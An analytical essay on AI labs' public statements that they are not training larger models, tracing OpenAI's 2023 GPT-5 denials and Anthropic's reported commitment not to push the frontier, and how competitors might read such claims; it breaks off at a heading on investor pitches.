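# AI lab statements that they are not training larger models, and how competitors read them

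## Training runs, the frontier and why competitors listen

Companies that build large AI models sometimes announce that they are holding back development. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in 2023 that it was not training GPT-5. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reportedly committed in its early years not to advance the frontier (the capability level of the strongest existing models), and both companies announced pauses or delays in 2026. A statement of restraint is a lab's claim that it is not doing, will not do, or has stopped some work that would raise capability. Such statements are addressed to governments, investors and the public as well as competitors, meaning other developers able to train models near the frontier. Competitors have a more practical use for them because they are deciding what to build next and how much to spend on it.

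### Training runs and the meanings of "larger"

A training run is one continuous computation in which a model learns from data, using many chips for weeks or months. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that training time for frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also judged that a run of more than about nine months makes poor economic sense, because a lab that started later would have better chips and methods and could overtake the earlier one.

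In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, a model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, developers set the model tasks and reward good results, which can raise capability without a larger pretraining run. Transformer gave two reasons for a lull in the growth of pretraining: labs ran short of chips, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. A run with 100 times the computation of GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips for months, when OpenAI had perhaps 500,000 chips in total. A lab in that position could truthfully say it had no giant pretraining run under way, even while its models kept improving quickly.

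Much of a lab's computing does not go into final training runs. Epoch AI compared total research computing with final training runs at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that the final runs took less than half at each. Three is a small sample, though the companies differ considerably in size, country and business model. The remaining computing includes experiments that determine what the next run will look like, and a lab can continue these while truthfully saying that it is not training a larger model.

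Then there is the word "larger", which people use for at least three quantities. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them against 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4, as scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Moonshot's model was by far the largest whose weights anyone could download. It was still 95 days behind the best public proprietary models at its release, by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

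"Larger" can also mean trained with more compute, the total number of calculations that go into training, or simply more capable, and a model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly an eighth as many. Yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's capability index, 150 to 147. Epoch labels both compute figures speculative, but they could be off by a lot without changing which model used more. By the same estimates, GPT-5 used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored some 24 points higher. Anyone who hears "we are not training a larger model" therefore has to ask which meaning the speaker intends, because a competitor may learn very little about capability from a denial that is accurate about compute.

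### What a competitor does with the news

A large training run takes months to plan and months to carry out. The developer has to secure chips and power, assemble data and run trial experiments before the main computation starts, so it commits money before it knows what the model will compete with. If a rival releases a much stronger model first, the new one may be out of date by the time it is released. If the rival has no such model coming, a smaller and cheaper run may be enough, and the developer has less reason to rush safety testing.

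The sums are large enough that small differences in timing matter. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had capital expenditure of about $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and negative free cash flow for the second quarter running. Not all of that money went on training, but a firm spending at that rate would benefit greatly from knowing whether its rivals will launch in March or in September.

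Developers with less money also listen because they may rely on the leader's models to keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) together, and asks whether such companies can keep pace through talent and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that relies on distillation competes with the leader's next model but can also learn from it. If the leader pauses, the developer has time to close the gap, but once it has done so it has nothing new to learn from. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices with more force, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

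### How far apart the labs are

The gaps between the leading US labs are small in late 2026. On 27 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took the lead with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By 17 November, Anthropic had regained the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, and a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had passed Google's to take second place (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Which model leads also depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), which used a benchmark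 built around fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

Google's year shows that competitors can plan badly if they read a gap in a lab's releases as lost ability or restraint. Its models shared first place in April, then fell behind as OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger ones. Google had released no proprietary model above its small, fast Flash class for more than seven months when it released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model scored 23 points above Google's previous model above the Flash class and returned the company to the top three.

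Chinese labs are further back, though how far depends heavily on the method. Raschka takes a model's score and looks for the first day on which a public proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 this put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model with downloadable weights, 93 days behind. Epoch AI found a longer average lag for Chinese models of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, on data whose newest models date from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for the best downloadable models of any country in the first part of 2026. In cyberattack and defence skills the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October, as Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*

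Dates are a better guide than point scores to how far one model trails another. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the best overall model and the best model it classed as open-weight grew from 3 points to 12, largely because the firm had changed the tests.

Amodei's own estimate fits these figures reasonably well. He wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026). He has an interest in describing the lead as short, because a shorter lead makes any delay by Anthropic look like more of a sacrifice. But the independent measurements do not contradict him, and they seem to show a Chinese lag of three to seven months in general capability.

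The measured gaps cover only models that people outside the lab can use or test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. A model held back that long would be further ahead of the public frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind it, so a leaderboard cannot show whether a lab that claims it is not advancing is telling the truth.

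### Three kinds of statement

A denial about the present ("we are not training X"), such as OpenAI's 2023 statement about GPT-5, describes a single moment. It can be true when made and false a month later without anyone having lied. It also leaves out preparation for training, and it depends on a name the lab chooses. Training a model called GPT-4.5 would not contradict a denial about GPT-5, however strong the model was.

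A policy about the future ("we will not push the frontier") commits the lab for longer, at least on paper. How useful the promise is to a competitor depends on its wording. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a narrow promise that Anthropic introduced in November 2026, to wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. An insider could check whether the company had kept to it by counting the days. A promise not to push the frontier is much harder to check, because someone has to decide which tests define the frontier and whether building a stronger model counts if the lab never releases it.

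A dated stop ("we have paused this run") specifies a piece of work and a period. Anthropic made a statement of this kind when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, although strictly it postponed a start rather than interrupting a run. Competitors can plan around the dates, but can't tell from them what the lab would have done in those weeks anyway. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and now be turning its chips to the later stages "as part of a natural cycle". If so, the dates would be accurate, but Anthropic would be showing almost no restraint.

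Stops in training are also temporary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the temporary slowdowns of summer 2026 as a first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Pacing, as the term was used in 2026, means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

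### How a competitor might take it

In the hopeful case, the competitor believes the statement, concludes that the race is a little less urgent than it had feared, and slows down or at least stops speeding up. Another LessWrong commenter, Jacob Young, argued for believing it on the grounds that announcing a delay this publicly and then racing ahead in secret would be such an egregious breach that somebody inside would blow the whistle. Whether anyone would do so depends on how many employees can see the relevant work and how safe they feel speaking up.

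A competitor may instead dismiss the statement as cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender, binds nobody and cannot be checked by its receiver. The competitor need not think the lab is lying, because an insincere lab could have said the same words just as easily. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, went further about Anthropic's earlier proposal for a coordinated slowdown. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the proposal as part of a safety narrative that strengthens Anthropic's market position. Anthropic had itself accepted part of the problem, saying that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and had a credible way to show that they had slowed.

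A stronger reaction is to suspect hidden progress. The competitor may think the lab has already finished its big run, has found a method that does not need one, or wants rivals to relax. Archimedes's question suggests this suspicion, and another commenter on the same post called the delay a possible "fake out". None of these people runs a competing lab, so their comments illustrate these readings but don't show that any competitor held them.

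A competitor may also fully believe the statement and use the time to catch up. If the leader made no progress for six weeks, a developer three months behind that kept its own pace would close nearly half the gap. Believing the statement therefore doesn't mean being reassured by it, which makes it harder to infer a competitor's beliefs from its conduct. A lab that buys more chips after a rival's announcement may suspect a trick or may have seen an opportunity. One that changes nothing may have dismissed the statement or may have had its budget fixed a year before. Telling these cases apart requires more than spending data; it requires some evidence of what the competitor believed when it made the decision.

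## OpenAI's 2023 statements that it was not training GPT-5

OpenAI first denied training GPT-5 in response to an open letter. In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In February, the bank Morgan Stanley had already argued from Nvidia's sales figures that GPT-5 was in training, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), and Digital Trends noted further claims about the model just before the letter appeared. The institute seems to have believed such claims. An early version of its letter, quoted in Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, asked for a pause on systems beyond GPT-4 "including the currently-being-trained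 GPT-5".

By the evening of 29 March, Wired had removed that parenthesis from its story to match the final letter, noted that an earlier draft contained an error, and added a comment from OpenAI. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company was not currently training GPT-5. This was the first of the denials, two weeks before the better-known one.

### Altman's answer at MIT

On Thursday 13 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined an event at MIT by video link and was asked about the letter. He said it lacked technical nuance about where labs needed to pause, then addressed the deleted parenthesis. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023), published the next day, quoted him as saying of training GPT-5, "We are not and won't for some time." He added that the letter was in that sense "sort of silly", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s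 Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*.

Altman was rebutting a claim that the Future of Life Institute had dropped two weeks earlier. The letter's remaining request covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name, and Altman did not say that OpenAI had no such system in training. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for how powerful a system is.

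But Altman also volunteered that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", which he said raised safety issues that the letter had left out. The Verge's *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5* (2023) warned that his comments would be little consolation to people worried about safety, since version numbers can mislead and OpenAI might release a GPT-4.5 first. OpenAI did release GPT-4.5 before GPT-5, 22 months after his comments.

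At the same event, Altman said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways. He was talking about parameter counts, and compared the race to increase them to the chip industry's old race for clock speed, The Decoder reported. Taken alone, the remark sounds like a second statement of restraint. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) quotes him as saying that the focus should be on "rapidly increasing capability", and that OpenAI would use several smaller models together if they would deliver it.

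Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, suspected that cost lay behind the remark, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million. Altman had said only that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Meyer went well beyond this by writing that the company was "in no hurry to develop GPT-5", and SiliconANGLE also overstated the denial, reporting that OpenAI was not training a new version of GPT-4.

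### The Senate testimony and the June remarks

Altman first put a time limit on the denial on 16 May, at a hearing of a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses whether they would support a six-month moratorium. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, replied that it covered only "systems like GPT-5", so even a signatory used the name as shorthand for whatever came next. Altman then said, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," and added that OpenAI had no plans to do so in the next six months, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

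This statement was much better than the one at MIT. It covered a specific period, ending on 16 November 2023, and Altman made it under oath, so a deliberate lie would have carried legal risk.

He also said that OpenAI was not holding back for safety reasons. He rejected what he called a "calendar-clock pause" and preferred audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. "We don't see reasons to not train a new one," he told Hawley. Nothing OpenAI had seen so far made it fear creating something dangerous during training, though he said this could change.

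A competitor listening closely would have learned that OpenAI had a gap in its training schedule and would resume when it was ready. Altman also told another senator that the company was "so short on GPUs" that it would rather people used its products less. A chip shortage explains a gap in training at least as well as caution does.

On 7 June he returned to the subject at an Economic Times event in India. "We have a lot of work to do before GPT-5," he said, as quoted in Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI CEO says GPT-5 training isn’t happening yet* (2023). The Decoder reported him as saying that OpenAI was "nowhere close to it" and was still looking for the new ideas it would need. Creative Collaboration went further, reporting that OpenAI had not started working on GPT-5 and was slowing down. In under three months, a denial that one specific model was in training had become, in some retellings,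 a report that the leading lab was slowing down.

### From the trademark filing to GPT-5

On 18 July 2023, OpenAI applied to register the name GPT-5 as a trademark in the United States, the first event that seemed to contradict Altman. McKay's *OpenAI Files Trademark Application for GPT-5* reported the filing alongside Altman's June remarks. The application is weak evidence of training, because OpenAI filed it on the basis of an intention to use the name, which requires no product. In its form to the US trademark office (USPTO, 2023), OpenAI also claimed priority from an application in Trinidad and Tobago dated 1 February 2023.

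US law gives an applicant six months to claim priority in this way, so OpenAI had to file by the start of August to do so, regardless of the state of its research. The name GPT-4 has the same priority date in USPTO records. OpenAI had evidently reserved both names six weeks before it launched GPT-4, and before anyone had asked it to deny that it was training GPT-5.

Altman's comments that autumn are more informative. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman says today's AI will be "quaint" by next year* (2023) reported that, at OpenAI's developer conference in early November, he said the company still had "a lot" to work out before it could train a model it would call GPT-5. He said it also needed more computing power, and he did not guarantee that the model would work. A week later he told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI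 development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) dates that interview to 13 November, three days before the six months covered by his testimony ended.

Altman distinguished between working on GPT-5 and training it. Futurism quoted him as saying that predicting the model's abilities before OpenAI had trained it was "a fun guessing game". The work included gathering data. Thompson reproduced a longer extract from the interview, in which the newspaper reported that OpenAI had asked organisations for large data sets that were not easily accessible online.

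In a notice about a new safety committee, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", which it did not name. Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024) dates the notice to 28 May 2024, thirteen and a half months after the MIT event.

In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-5, code-named Orion, was behind schedule. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, the newspaper's sources said that the project had been going for more than 18 months and that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each of which took months and fell short of what researchers hoped for. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model by mid-2024. Techzine, citing the same report, put the computing cost of a six-month run at about half a billion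 dollars.

In February 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, and it did so on 27 February. GPT-5 followed on 7 August, which TrademarkDir's *GPT-5 Trademark* lists as the date the name was first used in commerce. Users disliked GPT-5 so much at first that Altman brought back the old model and admitted OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025).

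### How the name and the compute came apart

The next big jump in training compute after GPT-4 came with GPT-4.5, not with GPT-5 as almost everyone who discussed GPT-5 in 2023 had assumed. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* called GPT-4.5 the company's largest and most knowledgeable model yet. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, placed it at the next order of magnitude of scaling (Kantrowitz 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*), which would mean roughly ten times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used only about three times GPT-4's compute.

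If both figures are roughly right, GPT-5 took about a third as much compute as GPT-4.5. OpenAI has published neither total, so the ratio could be well off. But the prices are consistent with GPT-4.5 being an unusually large model. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, an earlier model, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI could do this because it had found a second way to raise capability. Its *Introducing GPT-4.5* described pretraining and reasoning as complementary approaches to scaling. In reasoning, a model works through a problem before it answers, as o1 and o3-mini already did when GPT-4.5 came out. Neither of those models had a GPT number, so a denial about GPT-5 could not have covered them.

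OpenAI also changed how it used the word "frontier". In May 2024 it said it was training its next frontier model. Judging by the timing, that model was very probably GPT-4.5. But in the technical paper released with GPT-4.5, OpenAI wrote that it was "not a frontier model", then deleted the line hours later without explanation. A competitor relying on OpenAI's labels would have had trouble telling whether the model announced in 2024 had been released.

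### What the wording allowed

If OpenAI had started the Orion run on the morning of the MIT event, Altman's statement that it was not training GPT-5 would still be literally true, because the company eventually sold the resulting model as GPT-4.5. Altman almost certainly didn't plan this, since OpenAI was still treating the GPT-5 name as undecided in November 2023. But a later marketing decision can make a denial true if the denial refers to a model only by name.

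The word "training" also did not cover the preparation that comes before a training run. In an April 2025 OpenAI video about how GPT-4.5 was built, a member of the team said, "We started this project basically two years ago or so," according to Deciphr AI's notes, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. That puts the start around April 2023, the month of the MIT event. The team knew then that a big new cluster of chips was coming, and spent about a year preparing before it started the main training run.

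The preparation included "de-risking" runs, which test ideas on a smaller scale so that the big run does not fail expensively. A de-risking run trains a model that nobody intends to release, but Altman's denial did not cover this training.

The team's dates agree with the other evidence. A project that began around April 2023 and prepared for a year would start its main run in spring 2024, and OpenAI announced on 28 May 2024 that it had recently begun one. The Wall Street Journal's figure of "more than 18 months" means the project began no later than June 2023. TechSpot recalled claims from March 2024 that the model was already in training, which doesn't quite fit. If those claims were right, OpenAI was using "recently" loosely, but they would not contradict anything Altman said in 2023.

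A lab can also truthfully say it is not training a model when it has already finished training it. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. Throughout that winter, the company could have truthfully said "we are not training GPT-4" while holding the finished model, the strongest language model it had ever built. Later events rule out the possibility that OpenAI had already finished GPT-5 in April 2023, but competitors did not have that evidence at the time.

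"Some time" had no end date, so OpenAI could have broken the statement only by starting a training run within weeks. The schedule also depended on what others did. After the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to another Fortune (2025) article. A competitor who treated "some time" as a respite would have been relying on a timetable that OpenAI had never promised to keep.

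### What OpenAI was doing meanwhile

The "other things on top of GPT-4" probably meant plugins, which OpenAI had announced in March 2023. They let the model fetch information from outside its training data, run code and act on a user's behalf. Plugins changed what people could do with the model without requiring a new training run. Marcus told the senators that within weeks of their launch somebody had built Auto-GPT, a program that gave such a system access to the internet and to source code, and that it frightened him.

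OpenAI was also developing a new model, Arrakis. Victor and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* that engineers began work on it in late 2022 and that OpenAI had scrapped its launch by the middle of 2023. So Arrakis was very likely still in development when Altman spoke at MIT, and perhaps when he spoke in the Senate.

Arrakis was meant to run ChatGPT more cheaply, so it may not have been "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter's sense. But OpenAI also hoped it would show Microsoft how fast OpenAI could produce successive large language models, and some Microsoft executives were disappointed when it failed, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI therefore had reason to show its main backer in private that it could move fast, during the same months that much of the public heard it was slowing down.

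By November there were rumours of a model called Gobi that handled images and video as well as text. The Decoder (2023) mentioned it as a possible GPT-5 for spring 2024. No GPT-5 came out that spring, so the rumour deserves little weight.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, at its November conference, seven months after saying that it was not training GPT-5. The modest name may have mattered inside the company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's 2026 court case against Altman. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reported her testimony that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review by OpenAI's deployment safety board. This is only her account of the conversation, but if it is accurate, the concern Altman raised at MIT about safety issues in work that fell short of GPT-5 applied to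 his own conduct later that year.

### Were the statements true, and did they mislead?

As worded, the denials of March, April and May were very probably true. OpenAI was preparing the next large model from about the time of the MIT event and started the main run about a year later. It would have struggled to start sooner. In the same video, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5 and that the team had to train across several. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which weakens it, but the team members were explaining an engineering project two years later and had no obvious reason to defend a remark from 2023. The Wall Street Journal's sources, who were describing a failure, gave a similar starting date.

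The main doubt concerns the first of the two large runs that those sources described. According to TechSpot, it went slower than expected, which suggested that a full-scale run would take an extremely long time. It therefore sounds like a test for the full-scale run. If it took place in the second half of 2023, Altman's statement in May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within six months would depend on not counting a months-long test of the design as training. That distinction might be technically defensible, but a competitor trying to work out when the next model would arrive would have wanted to know about the test.

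Whether the statements misled people is harder to judge. Altman told the MIT audience that OpenAI was doing other work and that he cared about rapid gains in capability, and he told the Senate that he saw no reason not to train a new model. Nobody who heard all this should have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down. He also told the senators that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once "would not go well", and a year later OpenAI announced that its next training run had started, though it was not required to.

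However, Altman was asked about powerful systems and denied only that OpenAI was training a model named GPT-5. He didn't mention that a successor project was starting or about to start. His June remarks are harder to defend. "Nowhere close" was a fair forecast, since GPT-5 was 26 months away. The impression that OpenAI had not begun serious work was wrong if the team's own dates are right, though it may have come more from reporters' paraphrasing than from Altman.

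There is little evidence of Altman's motive. An email disclosed in Musk's case and reproduced by Willison shows that Altman considered how OpenAI's announcements affected rivals. In October 2022, he told the board that releasing a small open model would help discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The GPT-5 denial does not fit that pattern well, because telling rivals that the leader has nothing imminent would, if anything, encourage them and their investors. Altman may also have meant to make rivals relax, but there is no evidence for that, and the simplest explanation is that he wanted to correct a false claim about OpenAI.

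OpenAI's internal records could settle most of the remaining questions. The most useful would be a dated list of every training run above a certain amount of compute between March and November 2023, along with the first plan for Orion and the date it set for the main run. Records of what staff called the project at the time would also help. If they were already calling Orion "GPT-5" in April 2023, Altman was denying the training of a model that OpenAI had begun to plan under that name. His denial would still be true, but his failure to mention the planning would look more deliberate.

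## Anthropic's reported commitment not to push the frontier, and the dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic may never have made its best-known statement of restraint. In its early years, a number of investors, employees and AI safety researchers believed it had promised not to push the frontier. Most of them took this to mean that it would not release a model clearly stronger than those its rivals had released. In March 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its peers. Some who had believed in the promise accused the company of breaking it, while others answered that it had never made one.

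The belief was plausible. Amodei and six senior colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021 to do safety research on large models. A lab with that aim needs models close to the frontier, but it doesn't obviously need the most capable ones, and building them might speed up the race it worries about.

### What Anthropic said in public

Critics most often quote a line from Anthropic's March 2023 essay *Core views on AI safety*: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". In context, the line is much narrower than it sounds. Anthropic was explaining why it generally didn't publish its capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at tasks of any sort. It did not promise to stop doing that research or to keep the resulting models off the market.

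Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic said that safety research on large models may speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. The company called this a balancing act and did not say where the balance lay. It planned to make "commitments" in the near future to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. A lab could satisfy that condition while leading the field. If Anthropic already had a firm policy of staying behind its rivals, it is odd that an essay about its strategy left it out.

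Amodei had come closer to a promise a year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's March 2022 interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. He said "we" should not be "racing ahead or trying to build models that are way bigger" than those of other organisations, or stirring up excitement about giant models. The safety work should use models "reasonably close to state of the art". A model can beat its rivals without being much bigger, so Claude 3 could do so and still be consistent with his remark about size. Anthropic's advertising of Claude 3 is harder to reconcile with his remark about stirring up excitement.

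In the August 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei argued that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it had not caused the big acceleration of the previous winter, when ChatGPT took off. Once the acceleration had happened, he said, Anthropic did a lot of things to stay on the frontier. The interviewer asked what Anthropic would do when rivals were spending $10 billion on a training run. Amodei said it could fall back on weaker models if the frontier cost too much, though he doubted this would be worth much, or it could find a way to keep up and accept the trade-offs. He also thought that models might by then be dangerous enough to justify one lab or governments deciding not to scale so fast.

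Anyone who heard that interview could have known, seven months before Claude 3, that Anthropic meant to compete at the frontier if it could afford to. Its public statements show that it was reluctant to accelerate the field, and that this reluctance had weakened by mid-2023. They do not contain a promise, as one of the sharpest critics of the Claude 3 launch conceded at the time.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

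Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 probably persuaded more people than anything it wrote. According to its essay, the company trained the first version that spring and used it for safety research instead. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024), dated the decision not to release it to the summer, when the company had about 50 employees and had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Claude reached the public in March 2023.

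Amodei's explanation has changed slightly with each telling. In the 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it had put safety research ahead of public deployment. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, but "it's not totally clear-cut." In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, he said that Anthropic had feared it would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. These reasons are broadly compatible, but all of the accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, and the later ones emphasize the race more.

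Perrigo estimated that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei believes that the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". Accepting a loss that large is better evidence of intent than a statement in an essay. Many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic would put safety before money, and they trusted Amodei more than other executives who gave similar warnings.

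Amodei said on the podcast that Anthropic waited until someone else released a model, then felt free to release its own. This is very close to the policy that some people say he described to them in private. But he also called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic briefly had a stronger model than the public knew about. He seems to remember a single decision about one model, which makes his account weaker evidence of a standing rule.

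It is also unclear whether the delay slowed anyone down. Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months". One sceptic believed that word of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and guessed that there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. If so, the competitor that mattered most was reacting to the model Anthropic had built, and the decision not to release it made little difference.

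### What people heard in private

The evidence that Anthropic made such a promise comes mainly from private conversations. The most important account is from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who provided some of Anthropic's earliest funding. He wrote online that he had understood from Amodei that Anthropic had a commitment to "not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". This is Moskovitz's first-hand account of what he took away from a conversation, not a record of what Amodei said. The post later disappeared and survives in quotations by people who read it. Readers asked at the time whether the conversation took place before or after Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, but the answer never became part of the debate.

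Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on AI scaling, then described a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Gwern came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only "second-best models" to the public. It would wait for someone else to raise the level of publicly available models, then catch up. Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude fit this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

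This account is also first-hand, and more detailed. But Gwern wrote it about 17 months after the conversation, having already read what Moskovitz believed, and called it an "impression". Gwern may have remembered a loose description of strategy as a definite policy.

The difference between the two versions matters for Claude 3. Under Gwern's version, Anthropic could release only the second-best model, so even a narrow lead would break the rule. Moskovitz's allows a lead that isn't meaningful. People on both sides of the later argument often treated the two as the same promise.

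Gwern's version would not have reassured a competitor much, either. It allowed Anthropic to train the strongest model in the world and keep it in reserve. If a rival then released something better, Anthropic would be free to respond, possibly within weeks.

A third account comes second-hand from a critic of Anthropic, who reported in 2025 that Nishad Singh had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh is a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which held a large stake in Anthropic. As far as the critic indicated, Singh has not described the conversation publicly.

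Employees' recollections conflict. In 2023, about a year before the dispute, a reader commented on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the company's essay. The reader reported that an Anthropic employee had recently said the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack so that its research would be relevant, but "not at the actual front of the pack", to avoid accelerating the race. This is second-hand and the employee is anonymous, but the argument over Claude 3 could not have influenced either of them. The reader also noticed that the remark seemed to conflict with Anthropic's statement that it was deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had become smaller, which implied that Claude was still ahead.

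By contrast, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, said that when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He described the strategy at that time as an amorphous one of thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. He later added that he had talked regularly with senior staff before he joined and had heard of the supposed commitment only once, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider.

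Another participant in the discussion said that a different Anthropic employee had confidently called the idea widespread in 2022. Hubinger read that employee's words privately and replied that the participant had misdescribed them. Other readers can't see those words, so they have to rely on one side's account. At a later social gathering, several employees told a critic that not pushing the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been among the company's "de facto strategic priorities at the time". This account is also second-hand, but it describes a partial admission by people who had no reason to invent one.

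Together, these accounts make it likely that Amodei described a policy of restraint in releases to at least two people, and that some employees understood the strategy the same way. They do not show that he told anyone the policy would hold if circumstances changed.

### The pitch to investors

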